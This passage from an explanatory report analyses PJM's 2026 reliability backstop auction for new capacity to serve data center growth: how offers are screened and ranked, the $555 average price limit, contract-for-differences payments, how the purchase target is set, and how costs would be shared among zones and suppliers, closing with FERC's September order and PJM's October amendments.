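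PJM listed exclusions in an earlier paper with the same title, *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (June 2026). An owner cannot qualify by postponing a closure, renewing a license or switching fuels. PJM also excluded plants that stay open past their retirement dates under federal emergency orders, such as the Eddystone units. Otherwise, their owners could collect a long-term payment without building anything.

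A plant that already has a capacity commitment when bidding opens cannot take part either, according to PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement Execution* (2026), a presentation from August 10. PJM originally planned to announce this auction's winners on December 2, a week before its regular auction for 2029/2030, but bidding will now open almost three months after that regular auction. Unless PJM has changed the rule, a new plant that sells its capacity in December will therefore be unable to compete for a long commitment in March.

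The gas plant's developer would have good reason to stay out of the December auction, where it could earn at most $337.83 per megawatt-day for a single year. If many developers stay out, the December shortage could be a little worse.

### Collateral and screening

Each developer must post collateral by the time it submits its offer, as cash or a letter of credit. PJM sets the amount at 20% of what the plant would earn from its offer in its first three years:

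0.2 × $500 × 500 MW × 365 days × 3 years = $54.75 million

PJM returns the collateral within five business days if the plant loses the auction. If the plant wins, PJM holds the collateral until a year after the plant starts running. The collateral is less than 3% of the cost of building the plant, so it would discourage careless offers but would not prove that a developer can finish building it.

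PJM and its consultant therefore screen every offer on a pass-or-fail basis before comparing prices. The developer needs a construction schedule, a study of the grid connection, control of the whole site for at least three years, and a builder that has completed a similar project. Letters of intent do not count. PJM is stricter with plants that promise to open soon, as these examples from its August 10 presentation show:

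| Evidence | First delivery year 2029/2030 or earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Financing | Commitment letters or signed term sheets | Mandate letters or advanced proposals |
| Major equipment | Signed orders, reservations or invoices | Reservation with a deposit pending |
| Gas supply | Pipeline transportation agreement | Notice or attestation that a pipeline will expand |
| Permits | Applications already filed | Plan and timetable for filing |

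The example plant would open in 2029, so its developer would need a signed turbine order and a pipeline agreement by March 2027.

PJM loosened the screening slightly in October. In July, developers had five days to supply missing paperwork and could not submit anything after bidding closed. They will now have more time, including after bidding closes. PJM will also apply the site-control requirement only to projects it is not already studying for a grid connection, according to PJM Inside Lines.

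PJM declined to give winners the priority for grid connections that the governors and the White House had requested, so winners must go through the normal connection process. A developer has to include the cost of grid upgrades in its offer and pay anything above that amount itself. If PJM has not yet studied a project, the developer can use an independent consultant's estimate, so it could commit to a price that lasts more than a decade before it learns what the connection will cost.

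### Earliest first, then cheapest

PJM ranks passing offers by the first full delivery year in which the plant would provide capacity. It considers price only among plants that start in the same delivery year. Because a delivery year begins in June, a plant that opens in July 2029 would rank with those starting in 2030.

Suppose PJM wants 600 MW and receives these offers:

| Offer | Accredited capacity | First delivery year | Price per MW-day | Length of commitment |
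|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 MW | 2028/2029 | $600 | 15 years |
| B | 300 MW | 2029/2030 | $480 | 14 years |
| C | 300 MW | 2031/2032 | $400 | 12 years |

A and B win at a simple average of $540, although C is the cheapest. C would lose even at $50, because A and B together fill the target with plants that open sooner.

Under the July design, all commitments end on May 31, 2043, so plants that start later get shorter ones. A plant that starts at the June 2032 deadline gets 11 years. In an earlier version of the plan, commitments could have run from two to 15 years, according to Gravel2Gavel's *PJM’s Reliability Backstop Procurement Proposal*, a post on a law blog.

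PJM puts early plants first because they do the most to relieve the shortage expected in 2028/2029. From 2031, choosing A over C costs an extra $200 per MW per day for 300 MW, or $21.9 million a year. In return, the region gets 300 MW three years sooner. That could be a good deal if the shortage is severe in those years, but PJM ranks a plant that starts one year earlier ahead of a later one however large the difference in price.

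The auction's delay also makes the earliest start date harder to meet. PJM now plans to announce winners on May 10, 2027, less than 13 months before the 2028/2029 delivery year begins. Any plant that opens by then will probably be a small project, an expansion or a project already well under way.

PJM will not accept part of an offer. In June, it said it would rather finish below its target than above it, and would pass over a cheaper plant if another brought it closer to the target. Large plants will be harder to fit into the total if the purchase shrinks. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that analysts at Jefferies said the purchase could be as small as 630 MW. The 500 MW gas plant would then make up most of it.

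### The $555 limit

PJM will pay an average of no more than $555 per megawatt-day across the offers it accepts. That is the highest price on its demand curve for 2028/2029 without the temporary price collar, and it is 71% above the $325 that capacity sold for in July.

An individual plant can receive more than $555, as A does in the example. PJM considers A first but skips it because $600 on its own would exceed the limit. After accepting B at $480, PJM returns to the top of the list and can now accept A without exceeding the limit.

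PJM calculates the average from what it calls levelized cost. This is a plant's total payments over the commitment divided by its total megawatts, with both discounted at 9.5% a year so later years count less. A developer can ask for a different price and offer a different number of megawatts each year. In PJM's example, a unit whose price rises from $91 to $110 while its capacity falls from 10 MW to 8 MW has a levelized cost of $101.05.

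By this method, A and B average about $544. This is slightly higher than $540 because A's commitment starts a year earlier and so carries more weight.

PJM revised its proposed limit twice. In May, it proposed a ceiling two standard deviations above the average offer, which would have risen if every developer had asked for more. After receiving many comments, it proposed a fixed ceiling of $555 for each offer in June. That rule would have excluded A. The board switched to an average in July, saying this would still limit the total cost but give bidders more flexibility.

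Because PJM looks at the average price, it can accept an expensive plant alongside a cheap one. With B asking $480, A could ask for up to $621 and still win. If A asked for $700, the average would be about $597, so PJM would skip A and buy from B and C at an average of about $445. A developer that expects cheap offers from others can therefore try a higher price, though it would have to guess what those offers will be.

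In a July 27 letter, the board called the current path of rising demand and capacity costs "not sustainable", according to the American Public Power Association (2026). The $555 average protects buyers from an open-ended bill, but it does little to stop one well-placed plant from making a large profit.

### How winners get paid

The winners do not leave PJM's regular capacity market. They must offer their capacity at $0 in every regular auction held after the backstop auction, so they accept whatever price the auction produces. A contract for differences then brings their income to the price they offered:

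Yearly payment = (offer price − regular auction price) × delivered MW × 365

For the gas plant that offered 500 MW at $500, the result depends on the regular price:

| Regular price per MW-day | Income from the regular auction | Backstop payment | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $325 | $59.31 million | +$31.94 million | $91.25 million |
| $550 | $100.38 million | −$9.13 million | $91.25 million |

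When the regular price is higher than the offer, the supplier pays back the difference. PJM confirmed this in a second presentation on August 28, also titled *Reliability Backstop Procurement Execution* (2026). In one example, a 50 MW plant with a backstop price of $200 per MW per day sells its capacity for $250. It receives $12,500 a day from the regular market and returns $2,500, which reduces the bill of the companies that pay for the auction. Those companies would benefit from the contract if capacity became very expensive in the 2030s.

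The regular price in the formula is the plant's own average price across the auctions for that year. PJM's *DRAFT Manual Language for Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) limits the average to auctions held after the backstop auction. PJM has already held its main auction for 2028/2029 and will probably have held the one for 2029/2030 by March, so only the smaller follow-up auctions held closer to delivery would count for those two years.

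This could make the early payments much larger. One of PJM's examples uses a price of $75 for a follow-up auction. At that price, the gas plant would receive a backstop payment of $77.6 million for 2029/2030 instead of $31.9 million. Its total income would be the same, but much more of it would come from the companies that pay for the backstop.

The commitment covers only capacity. The plant's owner still has to buy fuel and sell electricity at market prices, and it keeps any profit. PJM considered also guaranteeing income from energy, which would have made a plant easier to finance, but decided that this would complicate its other markets and could weaken the owner's incentive to perform well.

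Over 14 years, the example plant's capacity income would total about $1.28 billion. At PJM's 9.5% discount rate, that would be worth about $690 million on the day the plant opened, or a little over a third of its construction cost. This would give a lender far more security than a single year's capacity price does, but the plant would still need to earn a substantial amount from selling energy.

PJM also considered keeping the winning plants and the customers who pay for them out of the regular auctions. It expected the cost to be about the same either way, but it did not want to start separating large loads from everyone else through a purchase it intends to make only once. Under the chosen design, the new plants will offer their supply in the regular auctions at $0, which could reduce what older plants earn.

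### If a plant opens late or delivers less

A winner whose plant is not ready by its first delivery year pays 20% of its offer price for every megawatt it promised. For the gas plant, the yearly charge would be:

0.2 × $500 × 500 MW × 365 days = $18.25 million

PJM gives this money to the companies that would have paid for the plant. After three years, it stops the charge and cancels the commitment, so the most a developer would owe is $54.75 million, the same as its collateral. PJM does not charge the developer if grid upgrades are the only cause of the delay and the developer can show that the plant is ready, partly by producing test power.

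The developer can owe more if it has also sold the missing capacity in a regular auction. PJM would still pay it the regular price but charge it 1.2 times that price for failing to deliver. At a regular price of $325, the developer would lose $82,500 a day, or about $30.1 million a year, under the two penalties combined. PJM said it wanted to enforce both obligations. A developer that expects the delay can ask to be excused from the regular auction, in which case it would owe only the backstop charge.

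Lost income is a stronger reason to finish on time. The commitment's end date is fixed, so a plant that opens a year late permanently loses $91.25 million in capacity payments, as well as a year of energy sales.

The penalties are weaker against a developer who decides not to build at all. If the cost of the $1.9 billion plant rose by 20%, the developer would need another $380 million and might prefer to pay $54.75 million to abandon the project. Buyers would not pay for a plant that never opened, but PJM could spend three years counting on it.

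Once a plant is running, its main risk under the contract is a change in its accreditation. If PJM cut the gas plant's accreditation by a tenth, the owner would deliver 450 MW instead of 500 MW and lose about $9.1 million a year. The owner would not pay the late charge, but it could face the regular market's penalty if it had already sold the missing 50 MW.

PJM said developers could manage this risk through their offers, for example by promising fewer megawatts or asking for a higher price. To help them, it planned to publish estimated credits for each type of plant through 2036/2037, and later in August it extended the estimates to 2042/2043. Estimates that far ahead will probably be rough, and cautious developers will ask for a higher price to cover the uncertainty. No developer can offer more than 120% of the highest credit PJM estimates for its type of plant.

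The main risks fall as follows:

| Risk | Who carries it |
|---|---|
| The plant costs more to build or connect | Supplier, because PJM does not adjust the offer price |
| Fuel costs rise or electricity prices fall | Supplier |
| PJM reduces the plant's accreditation | Supplier, which loses payment for the missing megawatts |
| The plant opens late | Supplier loses income and pays the charge, while the region has less reserve capacity |
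| The regular capacity price falls | Buyers, who pay a larger top-up |
| The regular capacity price rises | Supplier gives the extra income back |

### Paying each plant its own price

PJM will pay each winner its own offer price, a method known as pay-as-bid, instead of the single price it pays in its regular auctions. If PJM had used a single price in the three-offer example, B would have received A's $600 instead of $480, and buyers would have paid $13.1 million more a year.

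The actual saving would probably be smaller, because B's developer would have asked for more than $480 if it had expected A to win at $600. PJM acknowledged in its June paper that bidders would behave this way.

PJM preferred pay-as-bid anyway. Investors can learn from a single price what new capacity is worth, but PJM thought this would be less useful in an auction it plans to hold only once. It also wanted the purchase to resemble a private contract. Most companies that responded to its request for information had said they would rather make private deals.

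A more serious objection is that PJM will not test for market power or limit offers in this auction, although it does both for existing plants in its regular auctions. PJM argued that one high offer cannot raise the price other sellers receive, and that a developer it tried to restrict could stay out because the auction is voluntary.

The first reason does not fully answer the objection. A developer with one of the few plants that can open in 2028 can still ask a very high price for that plant, and the ranking protects it from cheaper plants that would open later. The second reason is stronger, since PJM cannot force anyone to build. But that still leaves the $555 average as the main limit on prices, and this limit will be weakest when other developers make cheap offers.

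### Plants in the wrong place

PJM will buy capacity for the region as a whole and won't require any of it to be near the data centers. A new plant in western Ohio could win a commitment even if most of the new demand were in northern Virginia.

PJM said it lacks the information to set local requirements for 15-year commitments because it does not calculate how much power each area can import that far ahead. It expects its connection studies and yearly transmission planning to make sure the power can reach customers. It also told data center companies to consider for themselves the risk of local power cuts if the new plants are too far away.

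That answer is reasonable for the 2040s but less convincing for the first few years. PJM already expects import limits in the Dominion and ComEd zones to be too low in certain emergencies, so it could have favored early plants there without predicting conditions in 2043.

Ignoring location can also raise the cost. Suppose the developers of two 500 MW plants each bid $500 per MW-day, but the regular capacity price is $450 in one plant's area and $325 in the other's. PJM would rank the plants equally if they started in the same year, but the yearly top-up would be about $9.1 million for the first and $31.9 million for the second.

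### Which technologies the rules favor

PJM's rules don't favor any fuel or technology, although the Energy Department promoted the auction as a way to build large baseload plants. Every plant competes on its accredited megawatts. In practice, the rules give an advantage to plants that can open soonest.

Ranking projects with earlier starts higher should help batteries and expansions of existing plants, which usually take less time to build than a large new power station. Gas turbines take three to four years to arrive, so a developer who ordered one after the results in May 2027 would get it in 2030 or 2031 and would rank behind everyone with an earlier start. Among gas plants, those whose developers have already reserved equipment have the best chance.

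A new nuclear reactor would almost certainly miss the 2032 deadline. A slow project that met it would still get a shorter commitment, leaving fewer years of guaranteed income to repay its lenders.

Some requirements work against the faster options. Companies that offer to reduce customers' demand must identify the sites and show contracts covering the full term of the commitment, but few businesses are likely to know how much electricity they will use in 2043. Battery developers may worry more about accreditation, since a battery's value in a shortage depends on how long the shortage lasts and what else is on the grid.

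PJM also pays a plant only for its accredited megawatts. A solar farm gets little credit for winter nights, so the auction would support less of its income than it would for a gas plant of the same rated size. The solar farm could still win with a low offer if it earned enough from selling energy.

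## How much new capacity the auction would buy

PJM plans to buy enough new capacity to fill the shortfall of 6,831 accredited MW left by its July 2026 auction, minus new supply that companies and utilities have arranged for themselves. PJM now intends to recalculate the shortfall, and by early November analysts at Jefferies thought the purchase could be as small as 630 MW, about the accredited capacity of one 800 MW gas plant.

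### How PJM calculates the target

PJM starts with the reliability requirement for 2028/2029 and subtracts the capacity it has for that year. Under the design PJM published in July, it then makes three deductions. Its June paper listed the proof it would want for each:

- **Private contracts:** a data center due to open by 2028/2029 has a service agreement with its utility and a final contract to buy power from a new plant.
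- **Utility plans:** a state has approved a utility's plan to build or buy new supply for such a data center, and the plant has applied for a grid connection or has a final contract.
- **Demand reduction:** a data center commits to cut its use on request from 2028/2029 through 2032/2033, or until it has a contract for new supply.

If contracts covered 1,000 MW, utility plans covered 600 MW and demand reduction covered 200 MW, the target would fall from 6,831 MW to 5,031 MW. PJM also caps the deductions in each area at the demand it forecasts there, so extra contracts in Ohio could not reduce the amount it buys for Virginia.

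The deductions keep PJM from buying a second plant for a data center that already has one. Demand reduction is less suitable as a deduction, because a data center could reduce the capacity PJM buys for 15 years by promising to cut its demand for five.

PJM leaves out utilities that secure all their capacity outside its regular auction. In July, it also planned to let some municipal utilities and cooperatives opt out, but it dropped that option in October. Areas that reduce peak demand through programs written into state law can still opt out with a plan lasting at least five years, according to PJM Inside Lines.

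### How the number shrank

| Date in 2026 | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| April | About 15,000 MW | Forecast growth in large loads from summer 2026 to summer 2029 |
| May | Not yet known | Shortfall in the next regular auction, minus new supply |
| July | 6,831 MW | Result of that auction, before deductions |
| October 29 | About 6,800 MW, to be recalculated | The same shortfall, with newer information |
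| Early November | As little as 630 MW | Jefferies' estimate after utilities lowered their forecasts |

The April figure measured growth in demand, so it did not account for existing plants that could serve some of that growth. PJM also planned to let local distributors set the final amount, which they could have lowered for data centers with their own supply or raised for customers missing from PJM's forecast.

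PJM's updated May proposal set the auction for September and changed the target to the shortfall for a single year. It left later growth to private contracts and would accept only documented deductions. Because the two targets measure different things, the drop from 15,000 MW to 6,831 MW does not mean that PJM expected half as many data centers.

The drop in the shortfall to 630 MW would instead come from lower demand forecasts. The reliability requirement moves with the forecast (S&P Global, 2026). At the ratio PJM used in July, each megawatt removed from forecast peak demand lowers the requirement by 0.94 accredited MW. If nothing else changed, forecast peak demand would have to fall by about 6,600 MW, or 4%, to reduce the shortfall to 630 MW.

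That is a large revision, but PJM made one more than half that size in January. According to Power Magazine, it cut its forecast for the 2028 summer peak by 4,414 MW, partly because it had vetted data centers more strictly. Without that cut, the July shortfall would have been roughly 11,000 MW. PA Environment Daily (2026) reported that PJM also lowered its 2027 forecast by about 4,000 MW, which reduced that year's shortfall to about 2,600 MW.

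PJM will set the final target on April 28, a month after bidding closes, so developers will have to post collateral without knowing whether PJM wants ten plants or one. Some may decide that a 630 MW purchase is not worth bidding on, which would leave PJM with fewer offers.

### How a data center gets into the forecast

Power plants must apply to PJM for a grid connection, but data centers apply to their local utility. PJM keeps no waiting list for large customers and relies on utilities to report them.

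PJM asks utilities for those reports in July, receives them in September, reviews them during the autumn, and publishes the new forecast in January. Twelve utilities presented their requests on September 29, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026).

PJM requires firm commitments only for the next few years of the forecast. It allows less certain projects in later years but discounts them. The target for 2028/2029 should therefore be based mostly on customers who have signed agreements, although an agreement does not guarantee that a building will open on time.

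PJM also adjusts its estimate of how much power a project will use. PJM's *Inputs and Modeling* (2026) uses a minimum of 36 months for a data center to reach full demand, and assumes it will use 70% of its final capacity unless the utility can support a different figure. A data center that asked for 300 MW would count as 210 MW. If its demand grew evenly over 36 months, it would add 70 MW in its first year.

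PJM has hired Charles River Associates to check the utilities' requests and produce a separate data center forecast, according to *Third Party Review of Large Load Adjustments* (Bobbio, 2026). The firm also acts as go-between for private contracts. That work could give it a good idea of which companies are ready to spend money, although the negotiations are confidential.

### Counting the same project more than once

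Suppose a developer wants one 300 MW data center and asks utilities in Ohio, Pennsylvania and Virginia how soon they could supply it, because the quickest connection may decide where it builds. If each utility reports the project, the three forecasts together include 900 MW of demand for it, even though no utility has made a mistake.

Nobody knows how common this is. The opinion piece in RTO Insider cites a former senior director at Google who thought there could be five to ten times as many connection requests as data centers being built. That is one person's estimate, and it covers requests, many of which PJM's forecast leaves out.

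Maryland's consumer advocate, the Office of People's Counsel, tried to test the totals against the money they would require. Its *Large Load Adjustments for the 2026 Load Forecast* (2025) noted that utilities had asked PJM to include 32 GW of data centers for 2028, which would cost $960 billion at about $30 billion per gigawatt. It also found that PJM's expected growth would match estimates for the entire country. The comparison is good evidence that the requests were too high, but it came before PJM finished reviewing them.

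Utilities must now ask large customers whether they have made duplicate requests elsewhere, and must give state or local regulators a chance to comment. They must also list existing and planned large loads separately in a new template, which Mooney introduced in June (*Updated Large Load Adjustment Request Template*, 2026). These checks are useful, but a developer that wants to keep its options secret may not answer fully.

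In July, PJM's board called for a registry of large loads and for requiring distributors to supply the information PJM needs to improve its forecasts (GridBeyond's *PJM Board directs FERC filing on Reliability Backstop Procurement*). If the registry identifies each customer, PJM could compare entries from different utilities and find projects that appear twice. But PJM might not catch a developer that had also applied in Georgia or Texas. For the backstop, distributors must report their firm large load growth before bidding opens in March.

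### Forecasts compared with actual demand

Doubts about data center forecasts usually concern projects that never appear. But in July 2025, data centers used more power than PJM had forecast that January. These are the four zones for which PJM (2026) gives both figures:

| Zone | Forecast data center peak | Actual peak | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion | 4,970 MW | 5,563 MW | +12% |
| American Electric Power | 1,761 MW | 1,726 MW | −2% |
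| ComEd | 546 MW | 623 MW | +14% |
| Public Service Electric & Gas, New Jersey | 289 MW | 255 MW | −12% |
| Total | 7,566 MW | 8,167 MW | +8% |

The comparison provides little evidence about 2028 because PJM made this forecast only six months ahead, when many of the data centers were already running. The backstop target depends on projects that may still be under construction. Several zones also had no usable data.

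The Maryland Office of People's Counsel also asked, in its *Comments Regarding Data Center Accuracy Report* (2026), whether the data centers' demand peaked at the same time as the whole region's, and whether the metered customers were the same ones utilities had included in the forecast. If the customers were different, PJM could have forecast roughly the right total while being wrong about which projects would open.

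Longer-term forecasts change a lot from year to year. In January 2026, PJM raised its 2031 forecast for ComEd by 3.7 GW and cut its forecast for American Electric Power by the same amount, Utility Dive reported. Changes like these can cancel out in the regional total and still leave PJM wrong about where the demand will be.

### What the purchase would cost

If PJM paid its full $555 limit and the regular capacity price stayed at $325, the yearly cost would be:

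| Capacity bought | Total payments to the new plants | Part above the regular price |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 MW | $3.04 billion | $1.26 billion |
| 6,831 MW | $1.38 billion | $573 million |
| 630 MW | $128 million | $53 million |

The April plan had no fixed price limit, so the top row is only for comparison.

The last column is the amount PJM would collect through the backstop charge. For 6,831 MW, PJM would collect the other $810 million through the regular auction, where all load-serving entities pay. PJM is short of capacity, so most of this money would pay for additional megawatts rather than come out of what older plants would have received.

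Over 15 years, the backstop charge would come to about $8.6 billion for 6,831 MW and $800 million for 630 MW. The actual totals should be lower, because plants that open after 2028 get shorter commitments and the average offer may be below the limit. But each $100 drop in the regular price would add about $249 million a year to the charge for 6,831 MW.

The largest yearly backstop charge for 6,831 MW would be about 3.5% of the $16.4 billion cost of the last regular auction. That is small for the region but could be large for the few companies that have to pay it.

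### Buying too much or too little

If PJM bought 6,831 MW but needed only 630 MW, the unneeded plants would add as much as $521 million a year to the backstop charge. A surplus would also lower the regular capacity price. That would benefit other customers but increase the charge, and the companies paying it could not cancel the contracts.

The plants might not stay unneeded for long. PJM's papers project a shortage of 50 to 60 GW within a decade, and its board expects large loads to add about 70 GW of demand by 2038, according to the National Law Review. If even a fifth of that demand appears, buying 6,831 MW a few years early would be a modest mistake. But these projections extend much further into the future than the firm contracts do, and critics trust them least of all the forecasts.

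Buying too little would leave PJM further from its standard of one shortage in ten years. *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026) describes a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator in which the worst case is shortages on more than 13 days a year by 2030. PJM could hold another auction if demand grew faster than expected, but the new plants would take years to start operating.

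Supporters of a small purchase can point out that lower forecasts also leave more time to plan and build new supply. In *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts*, the R Street Institute welcomes that extra time and calls for stronger checks on what utilities report. PJM does not have to meet the needs of the 2030s in one purchase, because it will keep holding regular auctions and data centers can keep signing private contracts.

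It is unclear why the utilities lowered their forecasts. They may have removed duplicates and stalled projects, in which case PJM should buy less. But they also have a new reason to report low numbers, because PJM plans to divide the backstop cost according to growth in large loads. In April, the consulting firm Ascend Analytics predicted that forecasts could become more conservative once they "carry real costs", which is consistent with both explanations (Ascend Analytics' *Key Implications of PJM’s Newly Released Proposal for its Backstop Procurement Process*).

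In PJM's *Stakeholder Feedback on Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), staff at New Jersey's utility regulator wanted to rely less on forecasts by making data centers commit to buying the capacity themselves. A company that has to pay for 300 MW is unlikely to request it in three places. PJM's board set aside a voluntary version in July, although it was the only proposal to win a supermajority of members' votes. A mandatory version would remove the board's worry about too few buyers, but PJM has limited power over retail customers.

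PJM also measures the shortage in 2028/2029, but many of the plants it will choose in spring 2027 could not open until 2029 or later. Even a perfect estimate for 2028/2029 would only roughly indicate how much capacity the region needs once those plants are running. For example, a 630 MW purchase might match the revised shortfall exactly but meet very little of the region's need in 2031.

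## How PJM would divide the cost among utilities and suppliers

Under the plan PJM filed in July, PJM would bill a data center for the backstop only if the data center bought its own wholesale power. Otherwise PJM would bill the data center's load-serving entity. PJM would divide the cost among zones, and then among the load-serving entities in each zone. FERC delayed this part of the plan in September, and PJM rewrote some of it in October.

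The backstop charge is only the part of the new plants' pay above the regular capacity price.

### A zone's share

PJM planned to base each zone's share on how much it expected the zone's load to grow between the summers of 2026 and 2028, using its January 2026 forecast for both summers. Where a zone contains several distributors with separately metered areas, such as a town with its own utility, each area would get its own share. The shares would stay the same for the full 15 years.

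Suppose the region expects to add 10,000 MW and one zone expects to add 2,500 MW, or 25%. If PJM buys the full 6,831 MW at its $555 limit and the regular price stays at $325, that zone's charge would be:

0.25 × 6,831 MW = about 1,708 MW

1,708 MW × ($555 − $325) × 365 days = about $143 million a year

If the regular price fell to $225, the charge would rise to about $206 million. If PJM bought only 630 MW, as the Jefferies analysts thought possible, the charge would be about $13 million.

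Fixed shares work well only if the forecast is right. In the next example, half of the growth expected in Zone A never arrives:

| Zone | Forecast growth | Fixed yearly charge | Actual growth | Yearly charge based on actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,500 MW | $143 million | 1,250 MW | $82 million |
| B | 5,000 MW | $287 million | 5,000 MW | $328 million |
| C | 2,500 MW | $143 million | 2,500 MW | $164 million |

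Zone A would pay about $61 million a year more than its actual growth would justify. A zone whose data centers all arrived after 2028 would pay no backstop charge, even though the new plants would help serve them.

Fixed shares still have some advantages. They keep the cost of a mistaken forecast in the zone where the mistake happened. If PJM updated the shares, customers in Zones B and C would pay for projects that Zone A's utility had reported and then lost. Fixed shares also stop a utility from reducing its bill later by lowering its forecast, although they give it a reason to report a low number at the start.

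Under PJM's *DRAFT Manual 18 Attachment F* (2026), an area would still owe its share of the charge if its utility left the regular auction after the backstop auction and secured all its own capacity.

### From the zone to the customer

Within each zone, the local distributor would assign the megawatts to customers, and each customer's supplier would pay for them. Distributors already do something similar for the regular capacity bill, based on each customer's demand when the grid peaks. In states with retail competition, the distributor and the supplier are often different companies, so the distributor may not owe any of the costs it assigns.

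In the 25% zone, the distributor could assign all 1,708 MW to five new data centers of 500 MW each. Each data center's supplier would then owe about $28.7 million a year.

PJM acknowledged that without state rules for data centers, "it is unclear to which customers those costs would be assigned". It would therefore use the existing peak demand figures and bill all load in the zone, including households, if the distributor assigned nothing.

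If the zone had a peak load of 10,000 MW and suppliers passed on the whole charge, a household using 3 kW at the peak would pay:

$143 million ÷ 10,000 MW = about $14,300 per MW, or $14.30 per kW

3 kW × $14.30 = about $43 a year

The charge would add about an eighth to the same household's $28 monthly share of capacity costs at the regular capacity price. This example is illustrative and doesn't forecast costs for any real zone.

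| Customer | Distributor assigns the cost to new data centers | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Household using 3 kW at the peak | Nothing | $43 a year |
| New 500 MW data center | $28.7 million a year | $7.2 million a year |

The fallback would therefore save each data center about $21.5 million a year, which gives data center companies a strong reason to oppose a state rule that assigns them the cost. A distributor that only owns local wires has little financial reason to insist on such a rule.

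Households in a fast-growing zone would also pay more under the fallback than if PJM had never tried to target data centers, because the fallback concentrates the cost in zones where data centers are growing and charges everyone there. The July auction bought 138 GW of capacity, according to EUCI's *Facing Economic Capacity and Regulatory Pressures PJM Offers New Policies*. If PJM had spread the backstop charge over everyone buying through that auction, the 3 kW household would have paid about $11 a year.

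### A $10 billion deposit

PJM also wanted security from the load-serving entities, since one could go bankrupt long before a 15-year commitment ends. In July, it set the requirement at $1.5 million for each megawatt of backstop obligation, due within 90 days of the delivery year. PJM could reduce the amount as the remaining obligation shrank.

The deposit would total about $10 billion across the full target, compared with a yearly charge of $573 million. For one megawatt, the charge in the example is about $84,000 a year, so the deposit would cover almost 18 years of payments on a commitment that lasts at most 15 years.

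PJM had some reason to ask for a large deposit, because the charge grows when the regular capacity price falls. At a regular price of $100, each megawatt would cost about $166,000 a year, and the deposit would cover only nine years. But a plant developer offering capacity at $500 would post about $110,000 per megawatt, less than a tenth of what the buyer's side would post. Part of the difference is reasonable, because PJM cancels a plant's commitment if it is three years late, while a supplier could owe money for the whole term.

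A supplier with a 100 MW obligation would have to post $150 million to secure a yearly charge of about $8.4 million. If a bank charged 2% a year for a letter of credit, the supplier would pay another $3 million a year and probably pass that on to its customers. A large utility might manage this easily, but a small retail supplier might turn data centers away.

The July plan also gave suppliers a reason to prefer the fallback. The $1.5 million requirement applied only where a distributor had assigned obligations. Elsewhere, PJM could demand security under its existing rules for customers that pose an unreasonable credit risk. If a state did nothing, its suppliers might avoid both the deposit and the work of charging data centers.

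### When a supplier fails to pay

If a load-serving entity defaulted, PJM would divide the unpaid amount among the others that owed backstop charges, in proportion to their bills. For example, if a company responsible for 10% of the total stopped paying and its deposit had run out, everyone else's charge would rise by a ninth, and the 25% zone would owe about $16 million more a year. A default in Ohio could raise bills in New Jersey, including household bills if New Jersey's zones were using the fallback.

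The plants' owners would still be paid, which should help them borrow. Old Dominion Electric Cooperative (ODEC), which supplies power to local cooperatives, had proposed spreading this risk more widely. In a February presentation to PJM's members, it suggested charging any default to everyone who took part in the auction, including the generators (ODEC, 2026).

ODEC also wanted each large load that signed up to commit financially to its full capacity amount. This requirement would cover both large loads that became load-serving entities and existing load-serving entities buying on a large load's behalf. Such a plan places the liability on a company that has chosen to take part, whereas under PJM's version a supplier can become liable either because a distributor assigned it an obligation or because the distributor didn't assign any.

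A developer can also default on the penalty PJM charges for a late plant, in which case the load-serving entities don't receive the money they would have been credited. The developer's deposit, which covers three years of penalties, reduces this risk.

### When a utility leaves PJM

Utilities join PJM voluntarily, so one could leave before the commitments end. The July plan put the cost of such a departure on transmission owners, the utilities that own the high-voltage lines. PJM cited a 2008 FERC ruling that a departing transmission owner must pay for capacity PJM has already bought for its area.

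A transmission owner whose area owed backstop charges would have to pay everything still due before it could leave PJM. PJM called this the "remaining notional value" of the area's share but did not specify whether to subtract what the plants would earn from the regular auction. For the 25% zone with ten years left, the bill would be about $1.4 billion with the subtraction and about $3.5 billion without it. PJM would credit the money to the remaining new large loads, and the departing utility could try to recover it from its own new large loads.

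The rules were different for an area with more backstop generation than it needed. PJM might keep the plants through an arrangement that treats plants outside its borders as if they were inside, at the transmission owner's expense. If this arrangement were impossible, the transmission owner would have to pay off the rest of each plant's commitment or take over the payments.

These terms would have protected lenders well and made it much more expensive for a governor to take a state out of PJM, as Josh Shapiro has threatened to do. But in a state with retail competition, a transmission owner may own no plants and sell no power, so PJM would have been asking it to guarantee payments for a product that other companies buy.

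### FERC's order of September 29

When FERC suspended the plan, it ordered a hearing on the three parts that deal with who pays. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice* lists them as the division of costs, the terms for departing transmission owners, and the deposits required from load-serving entities.

FERC's main concern was how to divide the costs, according to Howland. The order left developers with a fairly clear idea of how they would be paid, but the companies that would pay them did not know what they would owe.

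Ten days later, FERC rejected most of PJM's separate plan for large loads but accepted the plan's definition of a large load and its registry of them. PJM can therefore collect better information about data centers, but FERC's objections about jurisdiction give PJM less reason to think it could bill them directly.

### The Energy Department's filing

The Department of Energy also urged PJM to revise the plan. In October it intervened in the case with a filing that *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) described as rare. The department supported FERC's recommendations, asked for "accurate and transparent" information about demand, and wanted large users to be free to build, bring or buy their own capacity. Deputy Secretary James Danly said the reforms would prevent "unjust cost shifts onto existing customers".

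The department's most specific idea, which Howland quoted, was to track each project and record whether the developer opens, postpones, shrinks or abandons it. The department argued that this could help assign the cost of new plants to the customers responsible for them.

This is hard to reconcile with shares that stay fixed for 15 years. If PJM used the tracking to update the shares in the three-zone example, Zone A would pay $61 million a year less and the other two zones would together pay that much more, although neither had caused the problem. Tracking would be more useful inside a zone, where a distributor could move the charge from one data center to another as projects opened. It would also show which developers had cancelled, but collecting money from them would still require a contract or a state rule.

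### What PJM changed in October

PJM's amended plan kept the $555 limit and commitments of up to 15 years but changed each of the parts that FERC had questioned.

| Subject | July plan | October amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point for measuring growth | Forecast for summer 2026 | Actual peak in summer 2026 |
| Growth that counts | Load additions in PJM's January forecast | Firm large load growth, which distributors must report |
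| Supplier's deposit | $1.5 million per megawatt | A lower uniform rate, with revised payment terms |
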